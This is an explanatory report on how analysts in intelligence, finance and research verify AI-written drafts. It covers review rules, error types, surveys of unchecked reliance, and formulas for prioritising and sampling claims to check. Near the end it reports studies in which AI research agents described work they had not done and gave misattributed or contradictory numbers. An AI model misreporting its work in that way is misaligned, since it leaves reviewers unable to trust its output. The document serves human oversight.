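# Checking AI-Generated Analysis: What Professional Analysts Do and How Workload Affects Their Judgement

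## What AI-generated analysis is and how it reaches a reviewer

AI-generated analysis is any finding, figure, summary or judgement that an AI system produces for use in a professional product, such as an intelligence assessment, a broker's report on a company or a journal article. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text on request. It may supply one paragraph or the whole draft. The reviewer is the person who then decides whether the work is good enough to use, and is often someone who did not ask for AI's help.

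Reviewing involves two jobs. Verification means comparing one claim with evidence outside the AI's output, by opening the cited document or redoing the calculation. Evaluation means judging the finished piece as a whole, including its reasoning, what it leaves out and how confident it sounds. A draft can pass one and fail the other. For example, every figure in a company report may match the accounts even though the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

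### Where AI writes and where a person signs

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists six steps for an intelligence assessment: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Suppose policymakers ask whether a foreign government has acquired a certain missile technology. Their question guides what the agencies collect. Reports come in from human sources, intercepted messages and satellites. Staff translate, decode and sort this material, and then analysts weigh it, write a judgement and send it up for review. The finished assessment goes to the officials who need it, and their reactions shape the next round.

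Petersen (2005), in *Making the Analytic Review Process Work*, draws on more than thirty years of experience to argue that every piece of finished intelligence at the CIA needs three levels of review. The drafter's supervisor checks that the facts are right and that the draft describes its sources accurately. A middle manager examines the basis for the piece, such as its assumptions and the gaps in the information. An office director, or the staff of a senior officer, reads it as the audience will and asks whether a non-expert would follow it and find it convincing. Petersen calls the result a corporate product, meaning that the agency stands behind it, whoever wrote it.

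Although there are three levels of review, Petersen gives the analyst and the first supervisor almost all the responsibility for factual accuracy, because the higher levels are unlikely to catch factual errors. He remembers a draft that mentioned the border between China and Thailand, which does not exist. If an analyst lets AI write the draft and never opens the sources, the first supervisor may be the only person left who could notice such an error.

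AI is now used at several points along this path. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, an opinion piece, describes a National Security Agency program that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, and OSIRIS, a CIA tool that summarises open-source material and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot. According to the piece, an analyst may now get machine-made correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for source validation and product approval.

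The document a supervisor receives leaves out the rival hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed, as The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes. This was also true before AI, but the supervisor could then ask the author. Daniel Suitor, an engineer at the vendor Legion Intelligence, describes a further loss in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*. An analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an AI system knows what was left out, perhaps a warning about the source's reliability, but a reviewer who reads the resulting summary does not. Suitor's employer has a commercial interest in this problem, but the loss he describes is plausible.

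A bank's equity research report, which typically forecasts a company's earnings and advises clients whether to buy its shares, goes through fewer steps but needs more formal sign-off. The analyst collects company filings and market data, builds a financial model, writes the report and passes it to a supervisor before the bank publishes it. FINRA's *Research Analyst Rules*, which bind US brokerage firms, require equity analysts to register and pass an exam, and their supervisors to register as research principals. The analyst certifies the report and the supervisor approves its content; both are required. Where the rules require approval before release, later approval does not count, according to CertFuel's exam guide *Research Report Approval, Disclosures, and Dissemination*.

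Investment teams mostly use AI before they start writing. Those quoted in S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow* mainly use it to summarise research, review documents and look for information, though some also use it to edit draft reports and make charts. S&P reports that even regular users still check the outputs against established data sources. Klement writes in *The upside of AI for investment analysis* that practically all investment analysts now use AI every day, but S&P found uneven adoption, with some firms still testing the tools or restricting them.

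AI already produces whole first drafts in investment banking. Bankers at JPMorgan and Citi use Felix, an AI agent from the startup Rogo. Rogo's chief executive claims in Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Hiring Dilemma* that Felix produced a first draft of a 24-page deal presentation in 25 minutes. Equity research may be moving in the same direction. In July 2026 AIBNKO (2026) announced a platform that, in the company's words, initiates, produces and distributes research "entirely without human intervention". If that is literally true, no analyst certifies the report and no supervisor approves it.

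Academic researchers writing a literature review search databases, discard the papers that do not fit, extract the findings from the rest and write a synthesis. For a data analysis, they clean the data, run the statistics and write up the results. A language model can help with each of these steps, from screening abstracts to writing the code and the first draft. The researchers then submit the manuscript to a journal, whose editor usually sends it to a few outside experts for peer review and then decides whether to publish. The researchers put their names on the paper and answer for what is in it. Peer reviewers judge the manuscript they are given, and few of them open every cited paper or rerun the code, so checking the facts falls mostly on the people closest to the draft, as it does at the CIA.

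### What a person could have done by hand

How a reviewer can check an output depends a great deal on whether a person could have produced it. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, separates the two cases. AI-facilitated outputs come from tasks that analysts could do themselves if they had the time, such as translating messages or summarising a stack of filings. AI-generated outputs, in Ellison's sense, come from techniques such as machine learning that find patterns an analyst might never find alone. (Ellison's label is narrower than the ordinary phrase "AI-generated analysis", which covers both.)

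A simple way to check AI-facilitated work is to redo a sample of it. If a system translates 500 intercepted messages, a linguist can translate twenty of them and compare the results. Ellison thinks procedures that remind or require analysts to do this may often be enough.

A reviewer cannot make such a comparison for a model that uses years of shipping records to estimate which vessels carry contraband. Doing the same job by hand would take far too long, and the algorithm may be too complex for anyone to interpret its results properly. The reviewer has to ask instead whether the tool suited the problem, whether the data it learned from resembled the data at hand, and whether the output represents a description, a prediction or a cause. Ellison adds that people check results less carefully when they match what they expected. In the essay, Ellison argues for training analysts to ask these questions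 but does not test whether such training works.

The two kinds often occur together, as Ellison concedes. A draft may include a checkable summary of forty reports and also rely on a risk score that a person cannot recompute. But much of what language models write for analysts is of the facilitated kind. A person could have written the same summary from the same documents, and so can check it if they have the time.

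### Kinds of error and kinds of reviewer failure

Drafts can contain different kinds of errors, and one check will not find them all. The examples below are hypothetical, except for the one about a misreported source, which comes from Petersen.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented source | A literature review cites a 2019 trial in a real journal. The trial does not exist. |
| Real source that does not say it | The source reports that a country is attempting to acquire a technology. The draft has the country already in possession of it. |
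| Wrong number | The accounts show revenue of $4.2 billion. The draft gives $2.4 billion. |
| Right number attached to the wrong thing | The draft gives $4.2 billion as the company's profit. It is the revenue. |
| Omission | A summary of ten field reports leaves out the one that contradicts the other nine. |
| Unsupported inference | Sales rose after a price cut, and the draft credits the price cut without considering anything else. |
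| Misplaced confidence | Two second-hand reports become "almost certainly". |

Most of these faults are older than language models. Petersen had seen several of them when he wrote about human drafters in 2005. The invented source is the exception, because an honest analyst seldom makes up a reference, whereas a language model can produce one that looks normal. People in the field call this a hallucination.

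Verification works well for catching invented sources, misreported sources and wrong numbers. Petersen calls it a right-or-wrong issue whether a piece correctly reports what its source says. If the evidence shows only that a country tried to get a technology, a piece that reports it as showing success is wrong, even if the analyst is convinced that the country succeeded, because that is the analyst's own judgement. A number that appears in the source but is attached to the wrong item is harder to catch. A reviewer who searches the accounts for "4.2" will find it, and may tick it off without reading the label on the row.

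The other errors call for evaluation. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to know, or find out, what should have been there. Unsupported inferences tend to follow mild verbs such as "suggests" or "indicates", which in Petersen's experience usually introduce the analyst's pet theory, with some evidence for it but not enough. On confidence, Petersen distinguishes sharpening a judgement, which means stating clearly what it is and how sure the analyst is, from firming it up, which usually makes it sound more certain than it is. An AI tool that edits for clarity could easily firm up a judgement while the analyst believes the tool is sharpening it.

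Reviewers can over-rely on AI output by accepting it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it or redoing it from scratch when it is right. Under-reliance can look like diligence, but a reviewer who spends an hour rebuilding a correct table has an hour less to work on a wrong one.

Time pressure and a heavy workload might push people towards either failure. Time pressure means having less time for a task than careful work needs. Workload is the number and complexity of the tasks a person has to handle over the same period. An analyst with twenty minutes to clear a single draft is under time pressure, while one with fifteen drafts, two briefings and a trainee, but no deadline before Friday, has a heavy workload. Many people have both at once, which makes the effects hard to separate outside a laboratory.

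### How far the practice has gone

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much of the work AI did. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports Ellis as saying only that AI generated the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, summarising coverage by Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. None of the three articles mentions the report's subject or whether anyone read it before it went out.

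It was a first for the CIA but not for American intelligence. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, said that his agency was already circulating products that no human had touched. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* describes the label on these products, which tells the reader whether a machine interpreted the image or handled the dissemination. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. He also thought that a human might still need to double-check the model in work such as targeting and warning.

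Under Ellis's plans, the CIA intends to build AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reports. According to Defense One, they will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sound analysis. Officers are to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said of the co-worker. That limit will be hard to maintain, because key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and comparing a draft with the standards is a good part of what Petersen's first-level reviewer does. The same kind of tool would then help both to write the draft and to check it.

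Ellis said the agency's analysts are still experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them, according to The Cipher Brief. Meanwhile, the push to adopt the technology has grown stronger. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House directed military and intelligence operations to adopt advanced AI, ExecutiveBiz reports.

### The concern about reviewers under pressure

That same month Debora Pfaff, a research professor at the National Intelligence University, published a short note in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. Pfaff writes that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Under time pressure or a heavy workload, an analyst may accept AI content uncritically. In her account, the analyst used to make sense of the evidence but now becomes an "arbiter of synthetic cognition", someone who judges reasoning that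 a machine has already done. Her recommendations include audits and training.

Pfaff argues this but reports no experiment. The sentence about time pressure and workload cites no study, and the note gives no figures for how often analysts accept wrong AI output, with or without a deadline. The claim is plausible and comes from someone who studies the profession, but it is still a hypothesis. It predicts both that reviewers let more errors through when they have less time for a draft and that they do so when too many other tasks compete for their attention. These predictions need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other.

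## What the rules require and what analysts report doing

Whether busy reviewers check too little depends partly on how much checking the rules require. Some rules require a person to check what a draft contains. Others require only a disclosure, such as a note that AI helped, or a signature from the person who takes responsibility. A reviewer can comply with a disclosure rule without opening any of the draft's sources.

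### The nine standards for US intelligence analysis

The main rulebook for American intelligence analysis is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets policy for all the US intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and informed by all available sources, and to meet nine detailed tradecraft standards. The last column below, which is not part of the directive, lists what a reviewer would need to judge each point.

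| Standard | What the product must do | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods | The sources |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of the main judgements and the analyst's confidence in them, with reasons | The evidence and the analyst's reasoning |
| Information and judgement | Separate what the sources reported from what the analyst assumes or concludes | The sources |
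| Alternatives | Identify and assess plausible rival explanations | Knowledge of the subject |
| Relevance | Address what the analysis means for the officials who will read it | Knowledge of those officials' needs |
| Argument | Put a clear main message first and support every judgement with evidence and coherent reasoning | The draft for the logic, the sources for the evidence |
| Consistency | Explain how the judgements differ from earlier published analysis, or that they do not | The earlier products |
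| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements the information allows, without avoiding hard ones | The evidence and, later, the outcome |
| Visuals | Use charts, maps or images where they make the point clearer | The draft and the data behind the visual |

Most of these duties concern content, and a reviewer who has only the draft can't check many of them. For example, judging whether a draft describes a source's credibility properly requires looking at the source. But the directive doesn't require each claim to be compared with its source before release. It describes the qualities of a good product and leaves the method to the agencies.

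Agency heads must ensure that products apply the standards, run a programme that evaluates products against them, and have analysts trained on them every year. ODNI also periodically reviews the agencies and reports its findings to Congress. These reviews can show that an agency's sourcing is getting worse, but they are unlikely to stop an error in a draft due the next morning.

The directive also allows for deadlines. Agencies must apply the standards in a way that suits a product's purpose, sources, customers and production timeline, and timeliness is itself one of the standards. This is sensible, since a warning is useless if it arrives after the attack, however good the analysis. However, the directive sets no minimum amount of checking for products with short deadlines, so the supervisor has to decide how much to require.

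SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* argues that AI can produce what looks like an assessment without the work that used to support one. An AI-written product can have the right sections, a named threat actor and a phrase such as "moderate confidence", with no record of which source supports which sentence. The article goes too far in claiming that AI removes the author whom an evaluator could question, because an analyst usually still submits the draft and can be questioned about it, but that analyst may not know the answer.

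The rules on wording are especially easy for a language model to follow. Under Directive 203, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, and an analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A model can follow both rules even when it has no basis for the probability it gives.

### Citing sources and citing AI

Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite sources so that readers can trace the analysis back to its evidence. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote gives the source's producer, title, date, classification and page number, along with an identifier that lets a reader find it. It also briefly describes the source's quality, unless the main text already does.

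Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If AI has summarised a field report, the analyst should normally cite the field report itself. The text must explain the source's relevance unless it would be clear to any reader who opens the source. These requirements make checking possible but do not ensure that anyone does it. An analyst can copy an endnote that the AI supplied, and the directive has no separate step in which a second person confirms that the source supports the sentence.

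The directive applies only to the types of product that agencies designate. It defines a disseminated analytic product as one that, among other conditions, the agency has "reviewed or validated", but it does not describe how to do the review. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's products that no human has touched do not clearly meet this definition, unless testing the model beforehand counts as validating its later output.

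The rules make an explicit exception for time pressure. If a crisis or military operation makes full sourcing infeasible, the agency may send the product out without it, but must reissue the product with the sourcing within 30 days. The reader may have acted on the first version by then. For sources that change or disappear, such as web pages and chat transcripts, the agency must keep a record for at least a year. For a product with a stated time horizon, it must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter.

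Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 introduced rules for citing AI itself on 2 December 2024. It covers publicly available information, commercially available information and the open-source intelligence that analysts produce from them. Federal News Network reports that it replaced a non-public 2017 standard. The 2017 version did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research's guide to the new standard for practitioners.

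Pangea describes the approach as treating an AI tool like any other source. An analyst who cites a human informant notes what the informant could have known and how reliable the informant has been. For an AI tool, the corresponding details are its training data and its accuracy rate. The settings and the prompt also matter, because changing either can make the same model give quite different results. An analyst who used facial recognition to identify someone would need to record the system, its accuracy rate, the confidence score and the face database it searched.

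Zubic's checklist in *ICS 206–01* is more compact. For an AI-assisted source, it tells the analyst to record:

- the name of the tool or system
- the model version and relevant settings
- where the training data came from
- performance measures, such as precision (the share of the items it flagged that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct items that it found).

The performance measures suit a program that looks for tanks in satellite images, but they suit a chatbot less well because no single precision figure covers everything a person might ask it to write. Few analysts could describe a commercial model's training data in more than vague terms.

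The standard includes a sample note for generative AI, which Mason reproduces in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, on the blog of the software vendor Babel Street. The note names a fictional platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the whole prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader could use the prompt to repeat the request, although the model might well answer differently. The note discloses how the text was produced, but it contains nothing about whether anyone opened the National Geographic articles or whether they exist, so a reviewer should not treat it as evidence of a check.

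How much sourcing a product needs depends on what it is. According to Pangea, a full analytic assessment must cite its sources and describe the quality of each, while a curated report, such as a daily media summary, must identify its sources but need not describe them in the same depth. Mason reads the standard more strictly and expects every citation to include a description of quality. If Pangea is right, the lighter requirement applies to the kind of routine summary that agencies are most likely to hand to AI.

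Two of the standard's provisions do encourage analysts to examine the content. When a data provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created the data and any changes made since. MeriTalk also reports that agencies must minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. To follow that rule, someone has to evaluate the material before passing it on, though the agency again decides how thoroughly.

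### Who answers for AI-assisted intelligence

Under a separate directive, Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), intelligence staff remain accountable for the analysis and decisions they derive from AI. They must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace what it recommends. This gives them the authority to overrule the AI, but an analyst who never uses that authority has not obviously broken the rule.

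When AI has produced or substantially influenced data, agencies must also tell the recipients, for example through a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. They must audit their AI systems periodically and keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. Most of the directive does not apply to a free public chatbot that the agency has not modified and that staff use on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who uses such a chatbot for a finished product must still meet Directives 203 and 206.

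The status of part of Directive 505 is now uncertain. Its risk-management rules draw on a 2024 national security memorandum, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded on 5 June along with its associated guidance. The new memorandum called for a replacement policy within 90 days and directed agencies to update their own rules accordingly. It requires testing of AI systems and makes agency heads accountable for civil liberties, but it does not require analysts to check AI-written drafts, so agencies still depend on the older directives for that requirement.

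Those directives leave much open. The Cipher Brief lists questions the CIA now faces in practice, including what level of confidence should accompany a machine-generated insight and how to tell AI's synthesis apart from an analyst's judgement. The 2024 standard covers how to cite AI, at least for open sources, but even a perfect citation does not help much with validating the output.

### The rules in finance

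US equity research relies more on signed certifications. Regulation AC, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003, requires analysts to certify that a research report accurately reflects their personal views and to disclose whether any of their pay was tied to those views or recommendations. The rule concerns honesty, so an analyst who believes a wrong revenue figure can still sign the certificate truthfully.

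AI complicates even that signature. If a model generates an argument that a share is overvalued and the analyst merely sees nothing wrong with it, the report may not reflect the analyst's personal view. The analyst can adopt the model's view as their own, but presumably only after thinking about it.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, covers the content of reports in more detail in Rule 2241. Firms must have and enforce written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the purported facts in a report are based on reliable information. Every recommendation, rating and price target needs a reasonable basis, and the report must explain the valuation method and the risks. Rule 2241 comes closer than the other finance rules to requiring verification, but the duty is to have reasonable procedures, and the rule does not specify how many figures anyone must trace.

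Rule 2241 is more specific about research from outside companies. When a firm has to review such a report, its duty covers false statements that it should notice from reading the report or can recognise from information it already has, but it doesn't have to look for further evidence. A review that meets this standard would catch the "border between China and Thailand" in Petersen's example, but not a plausible but wrong revenue figure.

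Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise their staff through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the other rules. Under its supplementary material on correspondence and internal messages, a firm must record who reviewed a message and when, and merely opening the message is not sufficient review. FINRA wrote this about messages, not research reports, but a supervisor who approves an AI-written report after scrolling through it has not reviewed it sufficiently either.

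FINRA has not written a separate rulebook for generative AI. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, it reminded firms that the existing rules apply whatever technology they use. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review the outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias. The report creates no new legal requirements, so a human check of each AI output remains optional, but the analyst's certification and the supervisor's approval are compulsory.

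### The rules in research

Systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question and combine their findings, have the strictest rules for checking content. Cochrane, the best-known producer of such reviews in medicine, requires at least two people to independently extract the outcome data from each study, and to decide in advance how they will settle disagreements. If one person copies 24 deaths as 42, the other probably won't make the same mistake, and both will go back to the paper to resolve the mismatch.

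The protection comes from two people working separately. A researcher who checks a table AI has already filled in isn't extracting the data independently, because they have already seen the proposed answer. To keep the protection, the researcher would have to extract the numbers first and then compare them with the AI's. This takes longer, and researchers usually use AI to save time.

Four evidence-synthesis organisations (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint position on AI in 2025. They allow reviewers to use AI if they can show that it will not undermine the review's rigour. Reviewers remain responsible for the result and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. Reporting only discloses the use of AI, but reviewers also need evidence that the tool performs well enough for the task. That evidence is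 a check on the tool, though not on every number it produces.

Journals ask less of ordinary papers. Under the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals follow, a chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Human authors are responsible for everything they submit, must disclose how they used AI, and should carefully review and edit what it produced, since it can sound authoritative while being wrong, incomplete or biased. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. The advice to review carefully is a content duty, but journals mostly have to trust that authors followed it, because an editor who reads the disclosure still can't see the checking.

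### What people say they do

Surveys suggest that much AI output goes unchecked, at least in the workforce as a whole. In a 2026 survey, about a third of US workers said they rarely check it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The University of Melbourne ran the study jointly with KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI.

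The two figures can both be true because they measure different things. Someone who usually checks AI output but once pasted an unchecked paragraph into an email has still relied on AI without evaluating it. Neither figure is specific to professional analysts. The checking that investment staff described to S&P Global is more reassuring, but they were speaking about their own diligence.

Companies that sell to finance departments, including Workiva, Hebbia and Macabacus, have also published surveys. These companies have an interest in how worried or enthusiastic their customers are about AI, so their results need support from other sources.

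An analyst who looks up two of the forty figures in a draft can truthfully report checking it. Coverage, the share of checkable claims that the reviewer checks, is a more useful measure, but a survey question about habits can't capture it. Such a question also can't measure how many errors the reviewer missed while checking.

Research on the tools has a similar gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence and related work, and sorted them by the stage of work each mainly addressed. Fourteen dealt with collecting information, twelve with analysing it, six with verification and four with human review. Only two of the six verification studies offered a technical way to verify. The selection of studies relied partly on expert judgement, so another team might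 count somewhat differently, but the imbalance is large.

More than twenty of the studies name hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often it happened in a complete open-source intelligence system. That system, which looked up documents before answering, had a hallucination rate of 4%, with 96% of its citations and 92% of its facts accurate. If the 4% were a rate per claim, a draft with fifty claims would contain two invented claims on average, and a reviewer would not know which they were. The system used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and was tested on a private set of questions. Palmieri and colleagues point out that the figure came from favourable conditions and may not hold for a messier collection of documents. Accurate citations also don't guarantee that the draft chose the right evidence or weighed it fairly.

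Two studies in the review illustrate the gap between knowing the subject and producing a report that an analyst would accept. In one, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, against an average of 72% for 30 human experts. The other tested models on work modelled on Microsoft's security operations, where they had to sort 488 articles, search more deeply across 55 web pages and then draft a report. None reached a standard that analysts found acceptable when the task was to describe complex threat actors. Today's models would very likely do better than the older ones tested, but a high score on exam questions is still weak evidence that a drafted report is ready to use.

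According to the review, practitioners' own guidance is that AI produces plausible-sounding output and that the main new skill is learning to verify it. Palmieri and colleagues similarly recommend that AI help collect and sort material while analysts stay responsible for verification, reporting and support for decisions. This division of labour is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the analysts. In a small experiment that the review cites, ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe fake threat reports as real ones. The technology has been moving towards AI agents, but none of the studies of agents in the review tested whether human oversight works.

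## Deciding which claims a person must check

Analysts who are responsible for verifying a draft still have to decide how much of it to check, since few have time to check it all. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that a single AI-written research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that checking a hard one can take hours. They recruited PhD students to check reports in their own fields, but gave them only 40 claims per report, chosen for importance and risk. A reviewer with one afternoon also has to choose which claims to check, usually without a research team to help.

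### Dividing the draft into claims

A checkable claim is a statement that evidence could show to be right or wrong. The invented sentence "Revenue rose 12% to $4.2 billion, which makes the shares attractive" contains two checkable claims, the growth rate and the revenue, and one opinion. A reviewer can separate claims from opinions by hand. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, software that does this automatically. It splits a text into sentences, uses a language model to identify those that contain anything verifiable, and rewrites mixed sentences to keep only the verifiable part.

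Each claim also has to make sense by itself. Nobody can check "it fell by a third" without knowing what fell and over what period. *DecMetrics* (2025) includes a step, called decontextualisation, that fills in this missing context.

A draft can be split into larger or smaller claims. Huang and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim and marked the whole sentence unsupported if any part of it failed. This keeps the list short, but a reviewer may confirm one of four figures in a sentence and mark the others as checked too. Counting each number as a separate claim is safer in drafts full of numbers.

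### Ranking the claims

Reviewers should decide what to check first by considering how much harm an error would do, how likely the claim is to be wrong and how long the check takes. To judge the harm, a reviewer can suppose the claim is false and ask whether the conclusion would change. An error in a company's net debt would make the valuation wrong, whereas an error in its founding year would make the report look careless but wouldn't change the advice.

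Some evidence on the likelihood of error comes from finance. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI research agents from 2025 by having them write equity research reports on 25 large US companies, following the formats of two research firms. The average report had between 19 and 30 claims, most of them numerical. The cited source supported between 41% and 86% of the claims, depending on the agent and the format. Numerical claims were supported less often than descriptive ones in seven of the eight combinations of agent and format.

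These rates are rough because language models gave the verdicts, and some of the failures were links that the software could not open or that led to a general page. Newer agents probably do better. The finding that numbers fail more often than descriptions is more likely to last than the percentages.

The type of number matters too, but the most common type of unsupported number varies by tool. Ratings of companies' environmental and social record made up 31% of the unsupported numbers from OpenAI's agent, while items from financial statements were the largest group for Grok's and Perplexity's. These are shares of the errors, so a type may come first only because the reports contain many such numbers. A log of its own tool's mistakes will give a team a better guide.

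One way to combine the three considerations is to multiply the harm an error would cause by the chance of error, then divide by the minutes needed to check the claim. The figures below are invented.

| Claim | Harm if wrong (0–10) | Chance it is wrong | Minutes to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net debt used in the valuation | 10 | 8% | 4 | 0.20 |
| Quotation from the chief executive | 6 | 5% | 3 | 0.10 |
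| Market share from a paid database | 8 | 10% | 40 | 0.02 |
| Year the company was founded | 1 | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |

The scores are crude, so a reviewer shouldn't follow them blindly. The market share claim, for example, gets the same priority as the founding year only because it takes so long to check. If the recommendation depends on the market share, the reviewer should spend the forty minutes checking it, ask the author for the evidence, or remove the claim.

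### How many errors get through

A short formula estimates how many wrong claims will still be in the product after review:

**Expected escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c × d)**

A draft with N claims, of which a share p are wrong, contains N × p errors. The reviewer checks a share c of the claims, called the coverage, and recognises a share d of the wrong claims they check, called the catch rate. The review therefore removes a share c × d of the errors.

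Suppose a report has 80 claims, 5% of them are wrong and the reviewer's catch rate is 70%. The draft then contains four errors.

| What the reviewer checks | Calculation | Expected escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 claims | 80 × 0.05 × (1 − 1 × 0.7) | 1.2 |
| A random 40 | 80 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) | 2.6 |
| 40 chosen so that they contain 80% of the errors | 80 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) | 1.76 |

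The last row uses 0.8 instead of c because the original formula assumes that the checked claims are as likely to be wrong as the others, while ranking is meant to select claims that are more likely to be wrong. A ranking that puts 80% of the errors in the checked half recovers 60% of what the reviewer lost by checking only half the claims. A team can't know in advance that its selection contains 80% of the errors, but it can estimate the share by sometimes checking the other half as well.

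A 70% catch rate may be realistic for a professional. Huang and colleagues hid test claims with known answers among the claims their experts checked, and the experts, working without AI help, judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four-fifths of the test claims were false, so this figure approximates a catch rate. An organisation can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in the same way.

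Coverage and catch rate count equally in the formula. A reviewer who hurries through all 80 claims and catches only 35% of the errors will miss 2.6 of them, as many as a reviewer who carefully checks a random half. A record that someone "checked everything" therefore doesn't show that they caught more errors than a careful reviewer who checked half the claims.

The result is also only an average. If the errors are independent, a full check that catches each one 70% of the time still has about a 70% chance of missing at least one. In practice, errors often come in groups, since one wrong revenue figure also makes the margin and growth rate wrong.

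### When checking takes longer than writing

Suppose an analyst would need 480 minutes to write the 80-claim report by hand, while AI drafts it in 10. Using AI then saves time only if checking all the claims takes less than 470 minutes, or about 5.9 minutes per claim. At four minutes per claim, a full check takes 320 minutes and the analyst saves two and a half hours. A full check would take 640 minutes at eight minutes per claim, which is longer than writing the report by hand.

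Checking only 40 claims raises the limit to about 11.8 minutes per claim, less the time spent ranking, but lets more errors through. Someone who reports that AI saved half a day should therefore report how much of the draft they checked.

The comparison is slightly biased against AI because it omits the time spent reviewing reports written by people, who also make mistakes. But it also omits the time spent correcting errors found by the check, which biases it in AI's favor. A team that has these figures can easily add both.

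### Sampling a large batch

When AI has translated 5,000 messages or extracted figures from 2,000 filings, even the top half of a ranked list is too much to check. A reviewer can instead check a random sample to judge whether the batch as a whole is good enough to use. But if 30 randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. If 10% of the claims were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors only about 4% of the time, just under the 5% cutoff.

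If a reviewer finds no errors in a sample, dividing three by the number of claims in it gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. The limit is about 10% for 30 claims, 5% for 60 and 1% for 300. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the limit for 30 claims rises to almost 14%.

Sampling is less useful for a single report. If four of 80 claims are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 15% chance of missing all four. Checking a sample also lets the reviewer correct only the errors in it. A reviewer who finds several has to check the rest of the claims or reject the batch.

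A selection based on risk can't replace a random sample, because it doesn't measure the overall error rate. In Huang and colleagues' test set, 27% of the claims they had not falsified themselves turned out to be unsupported. The researchers had deliberately picked risky claims, so this figure isn't the error rate for the reports as a whole. A reviewer who wants both to find errors and to estimate the overall rate can spend most of the time on the highest-ranked claims and the rest on a small random sample of the others.

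### Software as a first filter

Software can shorten the list of claims before a person starts checking. In the most detailed test so far, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI research agents 15 open research problems, mostly from scientists at US national laboratories, and asked for a follow-up paper on each. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 papers on an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

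In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported numbers in the papers were mostly what they call misattributions rather than fabrications. The number existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand, and 211 of these were reported results rather than settings. Of the 211, 53 had no proper support, and 47 of those were misattributed. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another gave the result of a single run as the mean of three. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, which in the files was the number of seconds one step had taken. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimate that misattribution accounts for about four in five unsupported numbers.

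As with the "4.2" in the company accounts, searching for the number rarely catches this kind of error. In the study, between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims passed such a search.

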